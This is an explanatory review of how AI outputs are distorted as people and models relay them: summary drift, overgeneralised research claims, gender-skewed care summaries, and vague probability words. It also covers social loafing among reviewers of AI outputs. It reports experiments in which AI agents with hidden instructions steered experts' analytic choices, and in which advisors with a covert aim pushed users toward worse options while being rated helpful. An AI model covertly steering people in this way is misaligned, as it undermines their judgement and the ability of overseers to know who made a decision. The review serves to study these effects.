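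Readers noticed that the relayed story lacked information, rating it 2.86 out of 7 for whether it contained enough, compared with 3.49 for the original.

The finding about credibility comes from a different experiment, which used two of the sweetener texts. On a seven-point scale, the cautious text's credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 after relaying, and the assertive text's rose from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers also found the relayed versions more convincing and their level of confidence more appropriate, but were no more willing to use sweeteners.

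Almost any sensible editor would have made the originals more believable, since the cautious one called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar" and the assertive one called its conclusion "an irrefutable fact". A fairer test would start from a well-written report with justified hedges. The researchers also did not ask readers of the library story how credible they found it, so they could not show that the same text raised trust and lowered recall. Together, the experiments make it plausible that a polished summary could earn trust while leaving out what the reader needs, but they do not establish how often this happens.

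### How much depends on the model and the instruction

Ghafouri and Ferrara used one model and one short instruction for all of their chains. They expect the general pattern to hold for other models, but they did not test any. This kind of generalisation is common. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation research extend a finding about particular models to AI as a whole.

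The instruction may matter even more than the model. Asking for "the important parts" allows a model to leave things out. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that use language models to simulate human societies, repeats an earlier telephone game with 15 AI agents. Liu and colleagues had originally told each agent to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster. They drifted about as fast as when the agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible, although the difference only narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.079), so the two rates may not be the same.

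The audit examined whether AI agents are a good stand-in for people, and the researchers concluded that the prompt had produced the apparent accuracy of the earlier chains. This implies that no single rate of loss applies to every chain of machine summaries. The figure of 8.8 items out of 26 is specific to one combination of model, instruction and text.

Mohamed and colleagues also found that stricter instructions and a lower temperature each preserved more facts in translation. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy in repeated translation between English and French dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

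However, the audit measured accuracy by how similar each message was in overall meaning to the original, which is a crude measure for this purpose. The library story lost two thirds of its tracked items and still scored about 0.78 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The measure could also miss the removal of "may" from a sentence, which can change what a doctor does even though it barely changes the sentence's topic.

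### Summaries that claim more than the research did

A single summary can also change the scope of a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. It checked whether the summaries dropped the limits on who or what a finding applied to, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

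One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide were better than a placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without other treatment. It also reported no effect on body mass index. Meta's Llama 3.3 turned this into a statement that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, omitting the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

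Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained at least one conclusion that the researchers classed as broad. The number was higher in the summaries, and for some models it rose further when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Broad summaries out of 100, plain request | Broad summaries out of 100, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
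| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, so adding a line to the prompt may not be enough to solve the problem. Such instructions helped in the telephone games, but the studies measured different things. A summary can get every fact it mentions right and still apply the result to too many people.

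Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have set a lower standard.

A summary counted as broad even if it only changed the tense. In one of the paper's examples, bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer became "is associated", which few doctors would find misleading. The rates therefore overstate how many summaries could lead to a bad decision. Turning a finding into a recommendation was much rarer in the older models' summaries, but it is probably more dangerous. Pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study did worse when a wrong output also included advice on what to do.

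It is unclear why models generalise in this way. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions and unqualified general statements more highly than laypeople and experts did, which may also explain why they leave out qualifiers.

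Newer models did worse than older ones in most of Peters and Chin-Yee's comparisons, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts. But the most recent model in the study dates from early 2025. An organisation using a current model would have to test it on its own documents, since neither a model's age nor its general ability was a good guide to how it would summarise.

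### The same patient, described differently

A summary can also omit different things depending on who it is about. Rickman took 617 care records of older people from a London local authority and made a male and a female version of each, identical except for gender. He then had four language models summarise both versions. Any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

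Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma, also from 2024, described men's health problems more often and more directly. In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that the man had gone to hospital after a fall and been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man had suffered a serious fall and broken a bone in his neck, while the woman's summary referred only to her "current situation and her healthcare needs". Gemma used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men.

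The summaries contained almost no invented information. Rickman checked for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary used a term that was absent from the original. Gemma mostly left information out or made it vaguer. A check for false statements would have passed nearly all of these summaries.

Gender bias has also been found in models other than Gemma. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review from 2025, found that 15 of 16 studies of gender reported some bias, although they covered many tasks besides summarising. But Rickman's results differed between Llama 3 and Gemma, which were of similar size and came out in the same year, so it would be wrong to assume that every model has the same fault.

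Rickman did not test whether care managers made different decisions after reading the summaries. Managers use records like these to decide how urgently someone needs help. An in-person assessment may correct a wrong first impression, but a manager who reads that a woman had "health complications" has no particular reason to open the full file, and would not see the more detailed summary that a man with the same record would have received.

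## How do people change the meaning of an AI output when they pass it on?

People usually pass on an AI output in their own words. They may replace a probability with a word such as "unlikely", which the next reader interprets as a different probability. They may also leave out the evidence for a conclusion, or the fact that an AI produced it. In the hospital example, "cannot exclude" and a score of 0.30 became "pneumonia" after two short notes, though nobody meant to mislead anyone.

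### A number becomes a word, then a different number

In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, took this to mean about a 65% chance. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the sentence what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed giving each term a fixed range. Other organisations have since published scales of their own, and the ranges differ:

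| Wording | Kent, 1964 | US intelligence standard, 2015 | UN climate panel (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" or "virtually certain" | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| "Probable" or "likely" | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| "Probably not" or "unlikely" | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |

A score of 0.30 falls within all three ranges in the bottom row, so a junior doctor using any of these scales could write "pneumonia unlikely". Suppose a colleague reads "unlikely" on the climate panel's scale and takes the middle of the range, 16.5%. On the US intelligence scale, 16.5% is "very unlikely", which covers 5% to 20%. If the colleague writes "very unlikely" in the handover note and the consultant takes the middle of that range, the consultant will estimate the probability at 12.5%.

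Everyone followed a published scale, and the chance of pneumonia still fell from 30% to 12.5% in two hand-offs. A consultant who treats patients at 25% or above would have treated this one on the score, but will not on the note. (Doctors do not generally use these scales. Most people have no fixed scale at all, so real readings probably vary more.)

Printing a scale in the report doesn't solve this, because readers don't fully adopt it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities the panel's sentences expressed. People placed the strong terms closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult its definitions. Their readings were closer to the definitions when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word. Reading "very unlikely" as closer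 to 50% would raise the consultant's estimate, which might cancel part of the drift in the example. Whether a probability rises or falls along a chain therefore depends on both the writer and the reader.

In *Words or numbers?*, Dhami and Mandel (2021) argued that intelligence analysts should give probabilities as numbers rather than words such as "unlikely". The usual objection, that a number suggests more precision than the analyst has, is stronger for an AI score that nobody has calibrated. But replacing the score with "unlikely" doesn't make it better calibrated, and it hides that there was a score to check.

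The phrase "cannot exclude" is not on any of these scales. It only rules out a probability of zero, so a report could use it for a 2% chance or a 40% one. Losing the score was more serious than losing this phrase. If the software adds the phrase to every X-ray that has no obvious diagnosis, the reader learns almost nothing about this patient from it, and the junior doctor who dropped it lost less than it seems.

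### The conclusion travels without its evidence

In *Organizations*, March and Simon (1958) used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on only the inference. The recipient cannot judge the evidence directly and has to decide how far to trust the sender. The sender therefore gains influence over the decision, whatever their formal rank.

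Organisations need people to pass on conclusions without all the evidence behind them. A consultant with thirty patients cannot re-examine every image, and junior staff are there to reach some conclusions themselves. Without AI, a consultant who wants to reopen a question can ask the colleague, who can ask the junior doctor who looked at the X-ray. With AI, the software draws the first inference and the junior doctor may have read only its report, in which case nobody the consultant can ask has weighed the evidence.

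Experiments in which people pass information along a chain show which information is most likely to be lost. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) used 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. One online worker shortened an abstract to about 1,000 characters, another shortened that summary to 500, and so on down to 64 characters, or about ten words. Each abstract went through eight chains. Other workers wrote summaries of the same five lengths directly from the original abstract.

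Any ten-word summary omits a lot, and the comparison separates this unavoidable loss from the damage caused by passing the text from person to person. The researchers broke each abstract into short factual statements, and other workers judged whether each summary preserved, weakened, omitted or contradicted each statement.

The chains did worse than the direct summaries, and did worst on the study's conclusion, which they represented correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. They preserved details about the participants comparatively well. Of the facts that remained intact in the chains' shortest summaries, 29% concerned the participants and 4% were conclusions, compared with 14% and 13% in the direct summaries.

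One abstract reported that coffee drinkers in the study died more often, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. This finding is hard to shorten because its first half contradicts its second. In one chain, the summaries grew vaguer at each step, and the last one contradicted the original.

Workers who scored well on a quiz about the topic lost significantly fewer facts than low scorers when they summarised the original abstract. When they summarised someone else's summary, their knowledge made no significant difference to how many facts they kept. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the summaries they received already contained the errors. A consultant's greater experience may likewise do little to repair a poor handover note, unless it makes the consultant suspicious enough to open the file.

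A good summary can also help the next person. In summaries based on the best version from the previous step, most kinds of fact survived at least as well as in summaries of the full abstract. The main exceptions were the conclusion and the general description of the treatment. The researchers chose the best versions afterwards by counting surviving facts, which nobody in a real chain can do. Still, the result suggests that the quality of the first summary matters more than the number of steps.

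These workers had to halve the text each time and had no patient or colleague depending on them, so the rates probably do not apply in a hospital. As in the machine retellings, claims and hedges generally disappeared before places and quantities.

### People reshape a message to fit what they believe

People have opinions about what they pass on in conversation. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people pass information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent along chains of ten, each person telling the next. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and the accounts in different chains became increasingly different from one another.

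As people passed the message on, they preserved the sense of danger better than the facts. They adjusted the message to fit their own view of the risk, which influenced the next person's judgement. In computer simulations of this process, small initial biases grew more extreme, even where the original message contradicted them.

A doctor who already suspects pneumonia could pass on an ambiguous AI report by stressing that it flagged pneumonia and leaving out its uncertainty. A doctor who thinks the software raises too many false alarms could do the reverse. The consultant would then receive a note that mixes the doctor's prior opinion with the software's output, and would have no way to separate them.

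Retelling does not always make things sound worse. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, participants could send their neighbours a "safe" or a "danger" signal before a possible disaster. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when the danger was real. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round of a disaster, but warnings spread further in later rounds. Participants in both experiments could not reword the signals, so the results concern which messages people choose to send and how that choice changes with experience.

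### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The colleague in the hospital removed the software's name by shortening a note. A source can also disappear earlier, when the person who used the AI comes to see its suggestion as their own reasoning. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how this happens. The study came from Anthropic, which makes the AI involved.

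Fifty professionals with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of an action, each did an analysis with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service, which about 40% of them had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it, and had decided that the service needed to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%.

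The board had not defined productivity, so the analysts had to. They also had to make three other technical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes the options, and 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press account, gives the results for each:

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
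|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that did not, or compare their levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only farms that joined, or the whole membership | 81% |

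Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. It was not allowed to falsify data, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Overall, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would still match a coin flip half the time, so 86% overstates its influence. Suppose that a share f of the choices depended on the agent and the rest matched it only by chance:

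agreement = f + (1 − f) ÷ 2

With agreement at 0.86, f is 0.72, meaning that about 72% of the choices would have changed if the coin had landed the other way. The 95% confidence interval is 60% to 83%, and even the low end is a large effect.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares the agent's influence to anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal in a discussion pulls later judgements towards it.

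But analysts also gave up views they already held. In 38 cases, an analyst had expressed a preference before the agent did. The analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. According to 新智元, one analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

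IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. A sample of 50 is too small to rule out a moderate difference, so this does not overturn the earlier evidence that experienced people resist wrong advice better. Reasonable advice may also be harder to resist. The pathologists and radiologists in other experiments could sometimes see that the AI was wrong, while these analysts received a sound argument for a defensible choice.

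For the same reason, the trial does not fit the usual definition of over-reliance as accepting a wrong output. Neither option was wrong. The analysts' behavior was closer to delegating a decision their client expected them to make, and a reviewer who looked only for mistakes would find nothing to correct.

### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts answered questions about why they had chosen each option. They could not look back at their conversations with the agent, but they remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

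Some of the 77% may have come up with their reasons themselves. There are a limited number of good arguments for measuring yield per hectare, and a trained analyst might have given the same one without the agent. The near-verbatim answers are harder to explain this way. Those outside the 15% were not necessarily hiding anything either. They were asked why they had chosen an option, and most people answer that with a reason, whoever suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

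A manager also could not have learned who had made the choices by asking the analysts how confident they were. Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, and those who had departed from it at least once rated theirs at 73.

People are poor at reporting what influenced them in other settings too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgement.

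Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) recounts a more adversarial test, in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisors a hidden aim of steering people towards a worse option. In the test, 233 people consulted an advisor about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy. The hidden aim raised the odds that they preferred an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. Even so, 76% to 87% of them called these advisors helpful, depending on the advisor and the type of decision. People can call an advisor helpful without denying that it influenced them, but a supervisor who relied on user satisfaction would have missed the problem.

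### A weaker effect on the final recommendation

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favoured extending the service or ending it. The agent's direct influence was much smaller here. When it favoured extension, 54% of analysts recommended extension, compared with 36% when it opposed extension. The estimated effect of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), so the trial doesn't establish that the agent could change analysts' recommendations by arguing directly for one option. An effect of that size would matter if it were real.

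By this point the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less room for argument, but the agent had already influenced how they produced that estimate. In an additional exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted each recommendation to extend or end the service from the four earlier coin flips alone. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Because the analysis was exploratory, this is weaker evidence than the 86%, but it is plausible because each technical choice could move the estimate by several percentage points and the threshold was only 3% to 4%.

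### Were the analysts better off without AI?

Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI. Six of them made a serious methodological or coding error, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent.

These 11 had chosen not to use AI, so the difference could partly reflect who they were. In a group this small, one or two people would change the rate a good deal. The comparison is still a reason not to treat the trial as an argument for banning agents. An invalid estimate is worse for the board than a valid one based on the agent's preferred measure.

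A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite about errors. In it, 20 professionals thought aloud while using one AI agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and completed less as a result. Because all 20 used the agent, the study cannot show whether they would have done better alone.

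The Anthropic trial has other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Just under a third had two years or less of data analysis experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan before the results, but only after the first 17 participants had started.

The most important limit is that the agent was told to take a side. An ordinary agent might explain both options, which could make it considerably less influential. But ordinary agents have preferences too. According to KIberblick, an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. The trial did not measure how strongly that agent would argue for them.

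### What the board could and could not know

The analysts' report gave the board an estimate of the service's effect, a confidence interval and a recommendation. The board could compare the estimate with its threshold and see from the interval how precise the estimate was. If the report named the measure of productivity, the board could also ask whether that was the measure it cared about.

The confidence interval could easily mislead the board. It shows how much an estimate might vary because of chance in the data, assuming the method is right, but not how much the estimate might vary with a different method. With four decisions and two options for each, there were 16 possible analyses, and the board saw one. Suppose that yield per hectare gives an effect of 5% and yield relative to costs gives 2%. Each would have its own interval, and a board that received only one of the reports would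 not learn that the other measure pointed to the opposite decision.

This can happen with real data. Nesta, a British innovation charity, tested AI agents on an analysis that its own staff had already done, which used the same type of before-and-after comparison as the farming task. Different modelling choices changed the main result by up to 100%. Nesta's staff had concluded that the data violated the method's core assumptions. None of the agents' runs concluded this, and most described the evidence as reassuring or inconclusive. A board that received only the main result would have had no reason to doubt it.

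The farming board also could not know who had made the choices. An analyst's name on a report normally implies that a qualified person weighed the options, but in this trial it showed only that one had accepted the agent's choices. Asking the analyst to justify the measure would not have revealed who chose it, since most could give good reasons and few would have mentioned the agent. Turner worries about analyses that look sound but depend on judgement calls their author barely considered.

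The board could have asked how the result would change under the other options. The answer would have exposed the problem without anyone having to find out what the AI had done, but only someone who knew there were other options could have asked. A second report might give false comfort if the second analyst used the same AI with the same preferences.

### When the AI has gone but its error remains

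An AI can continue to influence people's decisions after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people classified images in a simulated medical task, and some of them had help from an AI that made a systematic error. Those who had help made that error more often than those who didn't, and they continued to make it when they later classified images without the AI.

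The disease and the images were fictional, so Vicente and Matute's participants had little knowledge of their own to check the AI's advice against. They may have learned the task partly from its answers. An experienced radiologist would presumably be less affected, but a junior doctor who trains alongside the software is closer to the participants' situation.

In a decision chain, the case file doesn't show this kind of influence. A doctor could truthfully write that no AI was involved in a case while applying a rule picked up from an AI the month before. A provenance record normally covers only the current case, so even a complete one would miss this.

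### Why people do not mention the AI

Some people deliberately hide that an output came from AI. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 survey across 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, more than half of the employees who used AI said they had hidden this and presented its work as their own. The exact share is uncertain because people may under-report such behaviour or interpret the question differently.

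People who use AI have a reason not to disclose it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who did not. An employee who discloses AI use may therefore lose trust that a less honest colleague keeps. A rule that requires disclosure without removing this penalty will probably get incomplete answers.

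Even an honest disclosure would have been of limited use in the Anthropic trial. All 50 analysts could have truthfully written "I used Claude Code for this analysis," but the board would not have learned from this that the agent chose the measure of productivity. The analysts were best placed to add that detail, but many of them thought the recommendation was mostly theirs.

How common this is depends on the type of AI. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Someone who asks a chatbot a question at least has to copy the answer into their own work. An agent makes many small choices as it works, and the user may not recognize some of them as choices.

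### How recipients treat advice from an unnamed AI

A missing source matters because people judge the same advice differently when they think an AI helped to write it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people identical answers to medical questions, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with an AI's help. People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought an AI had been involved, even if it had worked with a doctor.

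When a colleague relays an AI's suggestion without saying it came from an AI, the recipient presumably doesn't apply this discount. That could improve the decision if the AI is good and the recipient would have dismissed its suggestion unfairly. But the recipient also can't treat the suggestion differently in cases where the AI is known to be weak, such as X-rays from portable machines.

When a note omits its source, readers are also more likely to count the same evidence twice. A consultant who reads "pneumonia" in the handover note and then sees the software's flag might take the flag as independent confirmation, although the note was based on that flag.

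None of these studies followed an AI output through several people's retellings to someone who had to make a decision. In the 2019 experiment, people retold medical findings, but no AI had produced them. In the machine retellings, people only read the final result. The Anthropic trial followed advice from one AI to one analyst, and the board was fictional, so nobody acted on the reports. We therefore don't know how much of a score, a hedge or a source would survive three human hand-offs, or how often the loss would change what the last person does.

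## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

A second reviewer usually catches some of what the first one missed, but often much less than people expect. Many breast-screening programmes still have two radiologists read every mammogram, and some laws require two people to confirm a match that an AI suggests. How much the second person adds depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors and whether each still checks properly when someone else is checking too.

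### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of an AI's errors, and an objection from either is enough to stop an error. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss an error is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

But an error that one reviewer finds hard to spot is often hard for the other as well. The reviewers then have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same cases, and the calculation needs a second term:

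P(both miss) = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers miss the same errors. With miss rates of 20% and a ρ of 0.5, the share of errors that both reviewers miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, three times the 4% expected if the misses were unrelated.

Sharing a task can also make each person worse at it. If each reviewer's detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, the pair misses 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, even when their misses are unrelated. One person working alone misses 20%, so the second salary has bought very little. If the misses are correlated too, the pair does worse than one person:

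| | Unrelated misses | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer misses 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Each reviewer misses 40% | 16% | 28% |

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of correct outputs, and either objection stops the case, two independent reviewers will stop nearly 10% of correct outputs.

### People check less when they have a partner

Social loafing is putting less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured it in a simulated chemical plant control room. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, did two demanding tasks while an automated system diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click open two readings. Some were solely responsible for this checking. Others learned that a crewmate at the next workstation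 was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's performance would count.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 85. The gap widened during the 48-minute session, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and those with a partner checked slightly less.

Pairs covered 125 diagnoses between them, not significantly more than the 112 covered by one person. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137, so loafing removed roughly half of the gain expected from a second person. With so few participants, the remaining half could be real despite not being statistically significant.

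The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment could not show how many errors people would miss. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek reported two experiments in which the automation did fail. Participants who worked with a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone (the same relative drop as from 80% to 60% in the calculation above). The two partners combined performed no better than one person.

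Other participants with a partner expected to receive feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They monitored the system about as well as people working alone, and these pairs found more failures than a single person did. Since the feedback was due only at the end, expecting it must have made the difference.

An employer who wants the same effect needs to know which errors each reviewer missed, and click counts do not record that. A better method would be to plant known errors among the real cases and tell each reviewer how many they found. The results would also give an estimate of ρ.

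Larger groups may make loafing worse. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a 2004 calculation by Scott Sagan, who assumed that each added person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15%. In his calculation, crews of two or three still did better than one person, but larger crews eventually did worse. Suppose the reduction is 15 percentage points and a reviewer working alone catches 80% of errors. Two reviewers would then miss about 12% of errors, four about 18% and five about 33%.

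The earliest studies of automation bias in crews also found no benefit from a second person. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directives (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier's group found no obvious advantage for teams either.

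In Skitka's separate experiment with solo students, participants followed about 65% of the wrong directives. If two such people had judged independently and either could have vetoed the action, both would have followed only about 43%. Real crews evidently do not behave like two independent judges. But the 2000 study did not measure how carefully each crew member monitored the system, so it cannot show whether they loafed, persuaded each other or made the same mistakes.

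### When the second reviewer sees the first verdict

In most decision chains, people check one after the other, and the second person can see what the first one concluded. Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested this arrangement with a task in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. According to *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), second checkers who saw that the first person made almost no errors checked less and less often. They missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

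A blinded double check, in which the second reviewer judges the case without knowing the first reviewer's answer, prevents copying. But it may not be enough if the reviewer knows that someone else has checked the case. Unlike the second checkers, the people who worked alone had no earlier verdict to see and no partner to rely on, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of seeing the verdict. The control-room participants loafed even though a partition hid their partner's screen and they had been told not to talk. Individual feedback addresses this loss of effort, and there is no obvious reason not to combine it with blinding.

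Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch then replaced the first checker with a robot. They asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred, and participants had to move a small square over them to bring each part into focus, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. Half of the participants worked alone. The others believed that an industrial robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked the defects in red. (The arm only pretended to photograph them, and the researchers had placed the marks.)

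The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but five defects were unmarked in the last quarter. Participants who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five, while those who worked alone found 4.2. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and the difference would probably have been just short of significant in a two-sided test.

The two groups uncovered almost the same area of each board and spent about the same time on it. Both said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. If the robot group did worse, the cause was probably the same looking-but-not-seeing effect that Manzey's group found with automated fault diagnosis.

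Yet the robot and the person together did far better than the person alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so the pair missed about two, assuming the participants left the correct marks in place. People working alone missed about 19. Inattention caused the team to miss roughly one defect, but the robot's marks prevented many more misses. How far this applies to a real factory depends on which defects the system misses. In the study, the researchers chose which ones the robot would miss, and these were no harder to see than the others. A real system that missed mainly faint defects would leave the person with the hardest ones.

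Not every experiment has found loafing. In an earlier study that Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch discuss, people filling gift bags alongside a robot or another person worked as well as they did alone, although those with the robot tended to report less effort. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied people who evaluate inspection data for defects in safety-critical components, such as those in nuclear plants. First inspectors who expected someone to repeat their work put in as much effort as when they worked alone. Second checkers who heard that their predecessor was more experienced did better than expected. Bertović had predicted less effort from the first group and worse performance from the second, and suggested that the method might partly explain the results. Still, these findings are a reason not to treat the 25% figure as a constant.

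### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

A second reviewer may defer to a first verdict whether it came from a person or a machine. To measure how much the AI label adds to this deference, researchers must keep the verdict the same and change only its supposed source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*

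Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list on the same page showed which of the five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the fair grade was 8; in the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. The teachers were told whether a colleague or an AI had proposed the grade, and then gave their own.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were an average of 1.6 points from the fair grade if the proposal was labeled as an AI's, and 1.4 points if it was labeled as a colleague's. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened this gap by 22%, based on a statistically adjusted difference of 0.3 points. The unadjusted difference is 0.2 points, or about 14%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the gap was 1.8 points with the AI label and 1.9 with the colleague label, which was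 not a significant difference. The estimate for lenient grades is imprecise, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the proposed grade was too harsh or too lenient.

Simple deference to AI does not explain the result, because the label should then have made both errors harder to correct. General enthusiasm for AI cannot explain it either. The teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, and in both versions they rated the supposed AI grader as less able than the supposed colleague.

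Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and they attribute most of the label's effect to a belief in the AI grader's ability. This is hard to reconcile with the lower ability ratings. The teachers gave those ratings only after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The effect was concentrated among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, but this finding is also tentative because the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

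The teachers' failure to correct the colleague's grade may matter more than the effect of the AI label. The proposed grade was three points off, and the correct answers were on the page. Yet when the grade supposedly came from a colleague, nearly half of the error remained on average in the harsh version, and more than half in the lenient one. Some teachers may have had their own reasons for not giving two points per answer. But much of what looks like deference to AI could be ordinary deference to whoever judged first, and removing the AI or its label would not fix that.

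### When the second reviewer is an AI

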